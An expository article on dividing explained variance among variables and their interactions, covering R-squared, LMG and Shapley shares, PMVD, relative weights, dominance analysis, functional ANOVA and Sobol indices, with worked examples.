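# Percentage contributions of variables and their interactions in nonlinear predictive models

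## What a percentage contribution divides, and among what

A percentage contribution assigns one variable a share of an outcome, or of what a model can predict about that outcome. Researchers publish such figures in genetics, economics, ecology, epidemiology and machine learning. The textbook chapter *Partitioning variance* reports that genes account for 60 to 80 percent of the differences in height between people, about half of the differences in intelligence, and 20 to 30 percent of the variation in adult lifespan.

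To interpret a statement like "X contributes 40%", the reader needs to know which quantity the analyst divided, how the analyst removed X for comparison, and how the analyst split the part that X produced jointly with other variables. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that three choices of this kind are enough to specify 26 existing methods. The choices can be combined freely, but a method isn't fully defined until all three are made. A different choice can change the 40% to 0% or 100% with the same data, and sometimes with the same model.

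### Variance and R-squared

A predictive model is a rule for estimating one quantity (the outcome) from others (the variables). *Partitioning variance* fits one to 2,224 winning times from Scottish hill races, using distance, climb and the runner's sex. For a 6-kilometre race with 240 metres of climb, the model predicts a men's winning time of 1,286 seconds. The men's winner of one such race took 1,630 seconds, so the prediction had an error of 344 seconds.

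Percentage contributions require a measure of spread whose parts add up to the whole. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, meets this requirement here. The winning times have a variance of 9,759,500 square seconds, which is the sum of the variances of the model's outputs (9,158,100) and its errors (601,400). Standard deviations, the square roots of variances, do not add up in this way. Those of the outputs and errors are 3,026 and 775 seconds, which sum to 3,801, while that of the winning times is 3,124. R-squared is the variance of the outputs divided by the variance of the outcome, here the winning times, which gives 0.94.

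So distance, climb and sex explain 94% of the variance in winning time. In general, "X explains Z% of the variance in Y" means that knowing X reduces the variance in Y by Z% on average.

The 94% is a share of the variance, and the typical error shrinks by less. The standard deviation falls by about three quarters, from 3,124 seconds to 775. The figure does not split any one runner's time into a 94% part and a 6% part, or give the number of seconds that an extra kilometre adds. The remaining 6% need not be chance, since weather or slippery ground may account for some of it. The figure also depends on the model as much as on the variables, because a straight line fitted to a curved relation leaves variance that a better curve would have explained. "Explains" does not mean "causes" here, and a causal claim would need assumptions of its own.

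### Main effects, interactions and dependence

The 94% belongs to three variables together. Getting from there to one percentage each is harder, and two separate things get in the way.

The main effect of a variable is the part of the model's output that one can write as a function of that variable alone. Suppose the predicted race time is a fixed number of seconds per kilometre, plus a fixed number per metre of climb, plus a fixed difference between men and women. This output is purely a sum of main effects. An interaction is a part of the output that no such sum can reproduce. For example, climb and sex would interact if each metre of climb added more seconds for women than for men. Dependence is a relation among the variables themselves, regardless of how the model uses them. Longer races tend to have more climb, so distance partly predicts climb.

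*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) illustrates both interactions and dependencies with house prices. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone but highly predictive together, because it takes both to fix a location. Closeness to the ocean is useful alone, but longitude and latitude can replace it.

To keep accounts, analysts use a value function, v(S): the amount of the divided quantity that one obtains when only the variables in the set S are available. For explained variance König and colleagues use

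v(S) = Var(E[Y | S]).

To find v(S), we group cases that have the same values of the variables in S, average the outcome Y in each group, and calculate the variance of those averages. If S contains no variables, all cases fall into one group, so v(S) is 0. If the variables in S determine the outcome exactly, v(S) equals the variance of Y, or 100%.

König and colleagues prove that when two groups of variables are independent of each other, and the best predictor contains no interaction between them, the value of both together is the sum of their separate values. In that situation everybody gets the same percentages. The statistician Ulrike Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, an article of 2007, makes the same point for linear regression with uncorrelated variables, and shows where it breaks down. For two variables with coefficients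 b1 and b2, standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation r, the explained variance is

b1²s1² + b2²s2² + 2·b1·b2·s1·s2·r.

If both coefficients and both standard deviations are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, each of the three terms equals 1, so a third of the explained variance comes from the covariance term and belongs to neither variable in particular.

### The product and the copy

Two small examples from Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, push interaction and dependence to their extremes.

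In the product example, W1 and W2 are independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and the outcome is Y = W1 × W2. Whether W1 is +1 or −1, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is 0. Because this average doesn't depend on W1, W1 alone explains 0% of the variance in Y. The same is true of W2. Together they determine Y and explain 100% of its variance. Neither variable has a main effect, even though flipping W1 while W2 stays fixed always flips Y.

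In the copy example, W2 is identical to W1, and Y = W1. Each variable alone explains 100%, and so do both together, so adding either to the other explains nothing more.

The table compares these with a plain sum of two independent coin flips. Its last column averages the two earlier columns for W1 (alone, and added after W2). With two variables, this average is W1's Shapley value.

| Case | Both together | W1 alone | W1 added after W2 | Average of the two |
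|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: Y = W1 + W2 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Product: Y = W1 × W2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Copy: W2 = W1, Y = W1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

"W1 contributes 50%" correctly describes all three rows. Gao and Zhao object to the even split for the copy. They argue that if W1 is an online video and W2 an unauthorized copy of it, all the credit should go to the original. That may well be right, but it can't be calculated from v(S), because swapping the two variables leaves v unchanged. The argument depends on knowing which variable produced the other.

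A full list of the values v(S) separates the three cases here, where a single share does not, but even the full list can't always do so. König and colleagues consider Y = X1 + X2 + c·X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With c = 0 and no correlation, each variable alone explains 50% of the variance of Y and both together explain 100%. With c equal to the square root of 6 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of Y rises to 10.5, and each variable alone explains 5.25 of it, which is again 50%. The interaction makes the pair explain more than the sum of what each variable explains alone, the dependence makes it explain less, and the two effects cancel, so every v(S), as a percentage, is the same as with c = 0 and no correlation.

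### The quantity divided

Most published percentages divide one of four things.

- One prediction, measured from the average prediction: why the model returns 1,286 seconds for this race and not the mean of all its outputs.
- The variance of the model's output across all cases, whether or not the output is right.
- The accuracy gained over a baseline that uses no variables.
- The level of the outcome, meaning its average.

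*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) gives a separate value function for each of the first three. Output variance and accuracy are easy to confuse, but a variable's contributions to the two can differ greatly. If a model is so overfitted that its predicted times vary widely with the runner's bib number, the bib number accounts for a large share of the output variance, but on new races it adds nothing to accuracy or even reduces it.

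After settling on accuracy, one still has to choose what counts as 100%. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, distinguish a share of the fit that the model achieved from a share of the best fit possible. The choice makes little difference for the hill races, where distance alone accounts for 91% of the explained variance and 85% of the total variance. But if a model has an R-squared of 0.05, a variable that contributes 0.04 of it accounts for 80% of the explained variance and only 4% of the total. Acemoglu and colleagues also ask that v be 0 when there are no variables. A raw log-likelihood, a common measure of fit, is generally not 0 for this empty model, so the contributions add up to the improvement over the empty model rather than to the reported fit.

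In 1982, the political scientist Christopher Achen distinguished between dividing the level of an outcome and dividing its spread. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) defines both. Level importance is a variable's coefficient times its mean, which is the amount the variable adds to the average outcome. Dispersion importance concerns the differences between cases. Achen measured it by the standardized coefficient, which is the coefficient times the variable's standard deviation, divided by the outcome's standard deviation. Many later authors divide the variance instead. Achen thought dispersion was seldom what researchers wanted to know.

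Both kinds appear in a regression by Holgersson, Norman and Tavassoli (2013), in *In the quest for economic significance*. It predicts the logarithm of income for 3,037 poor children in Mexican cities, and the two kinds of importance rank the variables differently:

| Variable | Share of mean log income | Loss of R-squared without it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 45.9% | 0.069 |
| Family income | 8.1% | 0.131 |
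| Working hours | 8.3% | 0.035 |
| In school | −2.2% | 0.019 |

Of the variables, age contributes most to the mean, but family income matters most for the differences. The regression's constant, which is not a variable, accounts for another 39.6% of the mean.

But the 45.9% depends on the age from which the analyst starts counting. It compares the average child, who is nearly 16, with a hypothetical child of age 0, although the youngest child in the data is 6. If the analyst counts age from the sixth birthday instead, the regression makes exactly the same predictions, but age's share drops to about 28% and the constant's rises to 57%. Holgersson and colleagues prove that a variable's term keeps its size under a change of units, such as euros to dollars, but this does not hold for a change of zero point. Neither change affects the losses of R-squared.

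### Removing a variable

A fitted model needs a value for every variable, so an analyst who wants to test it without one must substitute something for that variable's value. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this. Baseline removal inserts a fixed reference value, such as the mean. Marginal removal averages the model's output over values drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the remaining variables. Conditional removal averages only over values that occur together with those of the remaining variables. The analyst can also fit a new model without the variable. König and colleagues note that refitting and conditional removal give the same result for the best possible predictor under squared error.

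Marginal and conditional removal agree when the variables are independent. Otherwise, marginal removal gives the model combinations of values that hardly ever occur, such as a sprint with a mountain's worth of climb, and the result then depends on how the model behaves where it had little or no data.

Suppose the fitted model in the copy example returns W1 and ignores W2. W2's contribution on its own then depends on how W1 is removed. Under marginal removal, W1 becomes a random draw and W2 has no effect on the output, so W2 contributes 0%. Under conditional removal, W1 takes the same value as W2, so W2 contributes 100%. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, distinguish a variable's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task. Here W2 has no importance to the model but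 is as important to the task as W1.

### Splitting the joint part

After choosing the quantity to divide and how to remove a variable, one must still decide how to divide the part that variables produce jointly. *Partitioning variance* enters the hill-race variables one at a time and credits each with the explained variance it adds. With distance first, then climb, then sex, the credits are 85%, 7% and 2% of the total. With sex first, then climb, then distance, climb gets 76% and distance 16%. The final model is the same in both cases, but distance and climb explain some of the same variance, and whichever is entered first gets the credit for it.

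Interactions pose the same problem even when the variables are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues use the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, with independent variables of mean 0. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 5, against an average of 0. The contribution of x1 is 1, or 20%, if only its main effect counts; 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 37%, if it also gets an equal share of each interaction it takes part in; and 3, or 60%, if every term that contains it counts in full. Summed over the three variables, the contributions under these rules are 60%, 100% and 160% of the prediction.

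Only the equal split adds up to 100%, which makes it convenient for a pie chart but gives little reason to think that x1 "really" contributes 37%. Grömping's 2015 review of the regression literature concluded that no importance measure yet had a convincing theoretical basis.

The choice also matters in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a model on California house prices and found almost no main effect for median income, but a strong effect once they counted its interactions, particularly those with latitude and longitude.

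Percentages for one model can conflict without anyone having made a mistake. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts between explanations of the same kind to two sources, how variables are removed and how interactions are treated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues in which variable rankings from methods that practitioners widely treat as interchangeable had median correlations below 0.5. It attributes this mostly to the methods computing different quantities. It recommends checking first that both methods explain the same output, then that they share a value function and a baseline, and then how large the approximation error is in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks should be called a real disagreement. A percentage reported alone, such as "40%", doesn't identify the output being explained, so readers can't make even the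 first check.

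## Dividing explained variance in linear regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each variable by a coefficient and adding the results. Unless the analyst adds product terms, the model has no interactions, so any difficulty in dividing its R-squared comes from dependence among the variables.

Two small examples show most of the disagreements. In both, X1 and X2 have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. There is no noise, so the two variables together explain 100% of the variance.

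- In the first example, Y = X1. X2 has a coefficient of 0, but because of the correlation it explains 64% of the variance of Y when it is alone in the model.
- In the second, Y = X1 − 0.5·X2.

### Five simple measures

Let b1 and b2 be the standardized coefficients, and r the correlation between the two variables. The correlation of X1 with the outcome is then b1 + b2·r, which is X1's own coefficient plus whatever X1 picks up from X2. Grömping's 2015 review discusses several measures that one can get from ordinary regression output. For X1, five of them are:

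- The squared correlation with the outcome, (b1 + b2·r)². This is the R-squared of a model with X1 alone.
- The squared standardized coefficient, b1².
- The drop in R-squared when the analyst removes X1 and refits the model, b1²·(1 − r²). The factor 1 − r² is the part of X1's variance that X2 can't predict. (Machine-learning researchers use the same idea under the name LOCO, and ranking variables by their t-statistics gives the same order.)
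- The Hoffman–Pratt product, b1·(b1 + b2·r), which multiplies the standardized coefficient by the correlation. Hoffman proposed it in 1960 and Pratt defended it in 1987.
- The sequential R-squared, which is the increase when X1 enters the model in a fixed order. It equals the squared correlation if X1 enters first, and the drop on removal if X1 enters last.

When r is 0, all five formulas reduce to b1². The same happens with any number of uncorrelated variables.

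When r is not 0, the measures differ. The squared correlation counts everything X1 can predict, including what it predicts only because it is correlated with X2. The drop on removal counts only what X2 can't predict in its place. The squared coefficient doesn't include the correlation between X1 and X2. In general, none of these three measures adds up to R-squared across the variables, but the product and the sequential increases do. The product adds up because, with a standardized outcome, R-squared is b1² + b2² + 2·b1·b2·r, and each variable's product is its squared coefficient plus half of the mixed term.

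The table shows the five measures for both examples. It also includes LMG and PMVD, two methods that average the sequential increases over different orders of entry.

| Measure | Y = X1: share of X1 | Y = X1: share of X2 | Y = X1 − 0.5·X2: share of X1 | Y = X1 − 0.5·X2: share of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 100% | 64% | 80% | 20% |
| Squared standardized coefficient | 100% | 0% | 222% | 56% |
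| Drop in R-squared on removal | 36% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Hoffman–Pratt product | 100% | 0% | 133% | −33% |
| Sequential, X1 first | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Sequential, X2 first | 36% | 64% | 80% | 20% |
| LMG | 68% | 32% | 80% | 20% |
| PMVD | 100% | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The −33% in the second example comes from the mixed term in the variance of Y, which is 1 + 0.25 − 0.8 = 0.45. The product assigns half of the mixed term, −0.8, to each variable. That leaves X1 with 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, or 133% of 0.45, and X2 with 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, or −33%. X2's share is negative because X2 has a negative coefficient but a positive correlation with Y, since it mostly moves along with X1. X2 still improves the predictions, and R-squared would fall by 20 percentage points without it.

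Grömping and many others reject the product for this reason. According to the review, even the product's current advocates treat a negative share as abnormal and would look for its cause before drawing conclusions about importance.

### Averaging over orders: LMG

Sequential shares add up to R-squared and are never negative, but the analyst has to choose the order in which the variables enter the model. In the first example, X1 gets 100% if it enters first and 36% if it enters second. LMG avoids this choice by averaging the shares from both orders, so X1 gets 68% and X2 gets 32%, the average of 0% and 64%.

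We can also get these numbers from the overlap between the variables. X1 alone explains 100%, X2 alone explains 64%, and both together explain 100%, so the overlap is 100 + 64 − 100 = 64%. X1 explains 36% that X2 can't, and X2 explains nothing beyond the overlap. LMG splits the overlap equally between the two variables (*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, 2021), so X1 gets 36 + 32 = 68% and X2 gets 32%.

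In the second example the overlap is 80 + 20 − 100 = 0. There is nothing to split, so both orders of entry give 80% and 20%, and so does any average of them. This is a coincidence of the numbers. If the correlation were 0.5, X2 would be uncorrelated with Y. It would get 0% when it entered first and 25% when it entered second, and the overlap would be −25%. LMG would then give it 12.5%. (The Hoffman–Pratt product would give it 0%, despite its coefficient of −0.5.)

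With p variables there are p! orders, which is 120 for five variables and 3,628,800 for ten. Fortunately the increase in R-squared when variable i enters depends only on which variables are already in the model, not on how they got there. Suppose that set is S, and that it contains |S| variables. They can come in |S|! different orders, and the p − |S| − 1 variables that enter after i can come in (p − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting the orders with the same S gives

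share of i = Σ [ |S|! · (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and v(S) is the R-squared of the model with the variables in S. For three variables, the weights are 1/3 for entering first, 1/6 for entering after each of the other two, and 1/3 for entering last. The analyst now has to fit one model for each set of variables, or 1,024 for ten variables. For thirty it is more than a billion.

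Lindeman, Merenda and Gold published the method in a 1980 textbook, but it attracted little attention, presumably because it required so much computing. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how others then rediscovered it under the names "averaging over orderings", "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". In 1992 Stufken noticed that the formula was already known in game theory.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

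The formula is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. The players are here the variables, and the amount that a coalition of players can earn is the R-squared of the corresponding model. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists four conditions that single it out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all players together.
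- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of the player's shares in the two.

(Shapley's own list had three conditions. As Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* states them, the efficiency condition also takes care of the null players.)

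The first two conditions are easy to accept for a regression. Shares also can't be negative, because R-squared never falls when a variable is added. The null-player condition rarely applies to a correlated variable, because a variable is a null player only if it adds nothing to any submodel. In the first example, X2 has a coefficient of 0 but isn't a null player, since it adds 64% to the model with no variables.

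Additivity is harder to justify, because an analyst dividing one R-squared has no second game to add. Neyman's theorem helps a little, since it requires the conditions to hold only for the game at hand and for games built from it by leaving out players and adding or subtracting the results. One can also replace additivity with the condition that a player's share depends only on the amounts the player adds to the various coalitions. With efficiency and symmetry, this again leaves only the Shapley value. Although it is still a choice, this condition seems more natural for variables than additivity does.

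Shapley shares divide the full model's R-squared and can't be used to predict how well a smaller model would do. The axioms don't require a model with X1 and X3 to have an R-squared near the sum of their shares, and in the first example X1 has a share of 68% but explains 100% alone. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) investigated this additive pattern in simulated regressions with 8 and 15 variables. Either strong correlation or irrelevant variables were enough to break it, and only a strongly nonlinear rescaling of R-squared restored it. The Shapley formula remains well defined in such cases.

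### Weighting the orders: PMVD

Barry Feldman objected to the 32% for X2 and devised an alternative called proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). It also averages the sequential increases over all orders, but it gives the orders unequal weights. An order's weight depends on how much of the explainable variance remains unexplained after each variable except the last enters the model. PMVD multiplies these amounts together, takes the reciprocal, and divides it by the sum of the reciprocals for all orders so that the weights add up to 1. Orders in which the strongest variables enter early get large weights because they leave little variance unexplained after each entry.

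Under PMVD, a variable's share shrinks to zero as its coefficient does. Suppose Y = X1 + 0.1·X2, still with a correlation of 0.8. If X1 enters first, the unexplained variance is 0.1² × 0.36 = 0.0036. If X2 enters first, it is 0.36, a hundred times as much. The order with X1 first gets 99% of the weight, and X2's share is 1%, compared with 35% under LMG. As the coefficient of X2 approaches 0, so does the weight of the order with X2 first, and the PMVD shares approach the 100% and 0% in the table.

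For two variables, the PMVD formula simplifies further. Each variable gets its own squared coefficient plus a share of the mixed term proportional to that square, so R-squared splits in the ratio b1² to b2², whatever the correlation. In the second example this ratio is 1 to 0.25, or 80% to 20%. Grömping warns that such simple rules don't carry over to three or more variables, but the weights are still concentrated. With three uncorrelated variables whose coefficients are 4, 1 and 0.3, PMVD gives the order from strongest to weakest a weight of 0.86, while LMG gives it one sixth.

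### Dominance analysis and relative weights

Dominance analysis, which the psychologist David Budescu proposed in 1993, assigns each variable its LMG share but also reports some of the detail lost in averaging. One variable "generally dominates" another if its LMG share is larger. It "completely dominates" the other if it adds more to every set of the remaining variables, a much stricter condition. The analysis also gives each variable a joint contribution, defined as the R-squared it achieves alone minus its LMG share, which is 32 points for each variable in the first example. A large joint contribution means that the other variables can also predict much of what the variable predicts alone.

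Relative weights are a shortcut for when there are too many variables to fit all the models. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, take the method apart into steps, which are easy to follow in the first example:

1. Replace X1 and X2 by two uncorrelated stand-ins, Z1 and Z2, that are as close as possible to the originals. With a correlation of 0.8, each stand-in has a squared correlation of 0.8 with its own variable and 0.2 with the other.
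2. Divide R-squared among the stand-ins. Because they are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with Y do the job: Z1 gets 80% and Z2 gets 20%.
3. Pass these shares back to the original variables, using the squared correlations from the first step. X1 gets 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, and X2 gets the other 32%.

This agrees with LMG, as it always does for two variables. The third step is essential. In the second example, Y is a multiple of Z1, so stopping after the second step would give X2 nothing, even though its coefficient is −0.5. An older method, published in the 1960s and later revived by others as "CAR scores", stops after the second step.

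With three or more variables, relative weights match LMG only approximately. Chang and Chen simulated a wide range of correlation patterns with 3 to 10 variables and found that the shares typically differed by one or two percentage points. The two methods also ranked the variables similarly, though less so as the number of variables grew. The approximation is worst when all the variables share a strong common component. Each stand-in then resembles all of the original variables about equally, so relative weights pull the shares towards their average, giving strong variables too little and weak ones too much.

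Thomas, Zumbo and two colleagues argued in 2014 that relative weights are theoretically flawed and that people should stop using them. Chang and Chen reply that the third step is one of many ways of passing the shares back, and that the method should be judged by how closely it approximates LMG. That seems right, but it means the method's theoretical justification can be no stronger than LMG's.

### An example with five variables

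Grömping applied all these methods to data on 182 Swiss provinces from 1888. The outcome is an index of fertility. The variables are infant mortality and the percentages of men in agricultural jobs, army draftees with the top mark in an examination, draftees with more than minimal schooling, and Catholics. The regression has an R-squared of 50.2%, which the table rescales to 100%.

| Variable | Sequential, from the top down | Sequential, from the bottom up | Hoffman–Pratt product | Relative weights | LMG | PMVD |
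|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11.5% | 3.6% | 6.9% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Examination | 72.5% | 2.6% | 25.3% | 36.1% | 38.7% | 23.5% |
| Education | 12.4% | 73.8% | 59.2% | 47.7% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Catholic | 3.1% | 19.6% | 8.1% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Infant mortality | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Examination results account for 72.5% or 2.6% of the explained variance, depending only on the order in which the variables enter the regression. The four methods that don't depend on this order rank all five variables identically but disagree on the sizes of their shares. Education's share is about 1.2 times that of examination results under LMG and 2.7 times under PMVD. These differences arise because education and examination results explain much of the same variance. Each alone would explain about 41% of the variance in fertility, while all five variables together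 explain 50.2%.

The form of the regression model is another source of uncertainty, and it may matter more than the choice between these methods. When Grömping allowed for curved effects of agriculture and Catholicism, R-squared rose by more than ten percentage points, and the shares of these two variables were much larger.

### Should a zero coefficient mean a zero share?

The 2015 review collects twelve proposed requirements for measures of importance. Three have wide support: the shares should add up to R-squared, none should be negative, and they should not depend on the order of the variables. Together, these three requirements rule out all five simple measures. LMG (with dominance analysis), relative weights, CAR scores and PMVD are the methods above that meet all three.

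Pratt's defenders start from other requirements. One is that the total share of a group of variables shouldn't change if the analyst re-expresses the group, for example by replacing two test scores with their sum and their difference. The Hoffman–Pratt product satisfies this, because the group's total depends only on the group's combined contribution to the prediction, and that stays the same. LMG doesn't satisfy it. Suppose that Y = X1, that X3 is a copy of X1, and that X2 is independent of both and has the same variance. The pair X1 and X2 then has an LMG share of 50%. If the analyst replaces X2 by X1 + X2, the pair contains exactly the same information, but its share rises to 58%. (Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, lists this property among those of LMG, but the example shows otherwise.)

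Grömping finds the requirement unreasonable because re-expressing a group also changes its correlations with the variables outside it. *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) is a reply. The 58% is awkward for LMG, but negative shares are a bigger problem for anyone who wants percentages.

The remaining dispute is about exclusion, the requirement that a variable with a coefficient of 0 get a share of 0. PMVD satisfies it and LMG does not. Feldman (2007) proves in *A Theory of Attribution* that only two methods, the ones behind LMG and PMVD, average added contributions over orders of entry and meet some general conditions. One such condition is that an unrelated extra variable must not change the weights of the orders among the others. Adding exclusion to these conditions leaves only the method behind PMVD. The method behind LMG follows if one instead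 requires that a variable which adds something in at least one order also do so in an order with positive weight. In the first example, X2 adds something only when it enters first, so the choice between the methods depends on whether that order should get any weight.

The case for exclusion is that X2 is only a proxy for X1, which predicts Y perfectly without it. For Y = X1, Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, give the Shapley share of X2 as r²/2, where r is the correlation between X1 and X2, so the share approaches one half as r approaches 1. In their second example, Y = X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3, where X3 has a correlation of 0.9 with X1 and X2 is independent of both. The Shapley share of X3 is 20%, while its share under an extension of PMVD to nonlinear models is 0.00005%. Redundant variables can also dilute the shares of the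 others. If p variables are perfectly correlated, each gets a Shapley share of 1/p, however few of them appear in the formula for Y.

According to Coleman, analysts often drop variables with zero coefficients before computing LMG. This removes X2 in the first example, but not X3 in Cho and Joseph's example, because X3's coefficient is tiny but not zero.

The argument against exclusion is that a coefficient of 0 doesn't show that a variable has no influence. Grömping makes this argument with causal diagrams, and it applies to Y = X1. If X2 influences X1, which influences Y, then raising X2 by one unit raises Y by 0.8 on average, and 64% of the variance of Y comes from X2. If X1 instead influences both X2 and Y, changing X2 has no effect on Y. Both cases produce the same data and the same regression, with a coefficient of 0 for X2. PMVD's share of 0% for X2 fits the second case but is badly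 wrong for the first.

LMG's 32% is halfway between 64% and 0%, so it matches neither causal explanation. Grömping defends this averaging as a natural result of not knowing which explanation is true. It is a reasonable compromise under that uncertainty, but it does not help a researcher who knows the direction of influence.

Exclusion therefore makes sense for prediction with all the variables at hand, but not for explanation without a known causal structure. PMVD also has a practical drawback. In Grömping's simulations with four variables, its shares varied distinctly more from sample to sample than LMG's when the variables were positively correlated.

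The Shapley value and its proportional alternative each follow from axioms, but the axioms come from game theory, and Grömping noted in a 2015 review that nobody had worked out what they imply statistically. She concluded that no measure, including these two, has a convincing theoretical basis. For a rough assessment, she recommended LMG together with the joint contributions, relative weights when there are too many variables for LMG, and PMVD for those who favour exclusion. She also predicted that statisticians would never agree on a single way to divide R-squared among correlated variables.

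## Dividing the output variance of a nonlinear model

Unlike the linear regressions above, a nonlinear model can contain interactions. If the variables are independent, interactions are the only difficulty in dividing the variance, and an exact method separates them from the main effects.

The quantity to divide is now the variance of the model's output. Most of the methods come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty about a computer model's inputs affects its results. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, note that these models, often from physics or engineering, tend to have few variables but can take a very long time to run. Machine-learning models run quickly but may have thousands of variables.

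### The functional ANOVA, term by term

Take the function f = X1 + X2 + X1·X2, where X1 and X2 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We can split it up from the simplest term to the most complex:

1. The constant is the average output, which is 0.
2. The main effect of X1 is the average output for a given value of X1, minus the constant. If X1 is 2, the output is 2 + 3·X2, which averages 2. In general the main effect is x1, and for X2 it is x2.
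3. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects, which is x1·x2.

With more variables the procedure continues in the same way. The term for a set S of variables is the average output for given values of those variables, minus the terms of all smaller sets inside S:

f_S = E[f | X_S] − Σ f_T, where the sum runs over all T strictly inside S.

The decomposition has 8 terms for three variables, counting the constant, and 1,024 for ten. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published it in 1948, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol built his sensitivity indices on it in the early 1990s. It is usually called the functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA.

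The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice all the covariances, so the variances of the terms add up to the output variance only if the covariances sum to 0. Here every covariance is 0 because the subtractions make each term average to 0 over any one of its variables while the others stay fixed. For example, x1·x2 averages to 0 over X2 for every value of X1. The main effect of X1 doesn't change with X2, so its product with x1·x2 also averages to 0 over X2, which makes the covariance of the two terms 0. The same argument works for any two different terms, since at least one contains a variable that the other lacks. It requires the variables to be independent, because the distribution of X2 has to be the same for every value of X1.

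In the example, the two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 1. The output therefore has a variance of 3, and each term accounts for 33% of it.

### First-order, total and superset indices

Sobol's first-order index counts only a variable's main effect. The total index counts every term that contains the variable. We can define both without writing out the terms:

first-order index of Xi = Var(E[f | Xi]) / Var(f)

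total index of Xi = E[Var(f | all variables except Xi)] / Var(f)

The first-order index of Xi is the average fall in output variance from learning Xi, as a percentage of the total variance. The total index is the average variance that remains when every variable except Xi is known, as a percentage of the same total. In the example, each variable has a first-order index of 33% and a total index of 67%, so the first-order indices sum to 67% and the total indices to 133%. Cho and Joseph give the general rule that the first-order sum leaves out an interaction between k variables, while the total sum counts it k times. Both sums equal 100% only when the function has no interactions.

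The two indices have different uses. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) lists several aims of a sensitivity analysis. One is to find the variable whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, and the first-order index is the right guide for this. Another is to find variables that the analyst can fix at some value without losing anything, which are those with a total index of 0. A first-order index of 0 isn't enough. In the product of two coin flips, both variables have a first-order index of 0% and a total index of 100%.

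For groups of variables there are more possibilities. Take Fumagalli and colleagues' function again, x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, and let each variable have a variance of 1. Each of the five terms has 20% of the variance. For the pair x1 and x2, an analyst could report any of these figures:

- 20%, for the term x1x2 alone.
- 40%, for all terms that contain both variables. This is the superset index.
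- 60%, for all terms that contain no other variable. This is what the pair explains by itself (Sobol's lower index).
- 80%, for all terms that contain at least one of the two (Sobol's upper index).

Gao and Zhao show that all four figures come from a single probability distribution. If we draw one of the five terms at random, with probabilities equal to their shares of the variance, the figures are the probabilities that the term involves exactly x1 and x2, at least both of them, no variables other than these two, and at least one of them. "The interaction of x1 and x2 accounts for 40%" can therefore be correct even though the term x1x2 accounts for only 20% of the variance.

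### The equal split of interactions

To get one percentage per variable with a sum of 100%, we have to divide the interactions. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen proved that, with independent variables, the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the variables in it:

Shapley share of Xi = Σ Var(f_S) / (|S| · Var(f)), where the sum runs over all sets S that contain Xi.

The variance of an interaction among k variables becomes explainable only when the last of them enters. Each variable is last in 1/k of the orders of entry, so on average each gets 1/k of the variance. We can also treat each term as a separate game and add the games together, which gives the additivity axiom a natural meaning that it lacked for a single R-squared.

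In the two-variable example, each variable has a Shapley share of 50%, the sum of its 33% main effect and half of the 33% interaction. When the variables are independent, a variable's Shapley share always lies between its first-order and total indices.

### The same function with a different mean

Now suppose that X2 has a mean of 2 instead of 0, and that nothing else changes. Write X2 as 2 + Z, where Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Then

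f = X1 + (2 + Z) + X1·(2 + Z) = 2 + 3·X1 + Z + X1·Z.

The three terms have variances of 9, 1 and 1, so X1's main effect now accounts for 82% of the variance, and X2's main effect and the interaction account for 9% each. The table also includes a mean of −1, where X1's main effect is zero.

| | Mean of X2 is 0 | Mean of X2 is 2 | Mean of X2 is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 3 | 11 | 2 |
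| First-order index of X1 | 33% | 82% | 0% |
| First-order index of X2 | 33% | 9% | 50% |
| Interaction | 33% | 9% | 50% |
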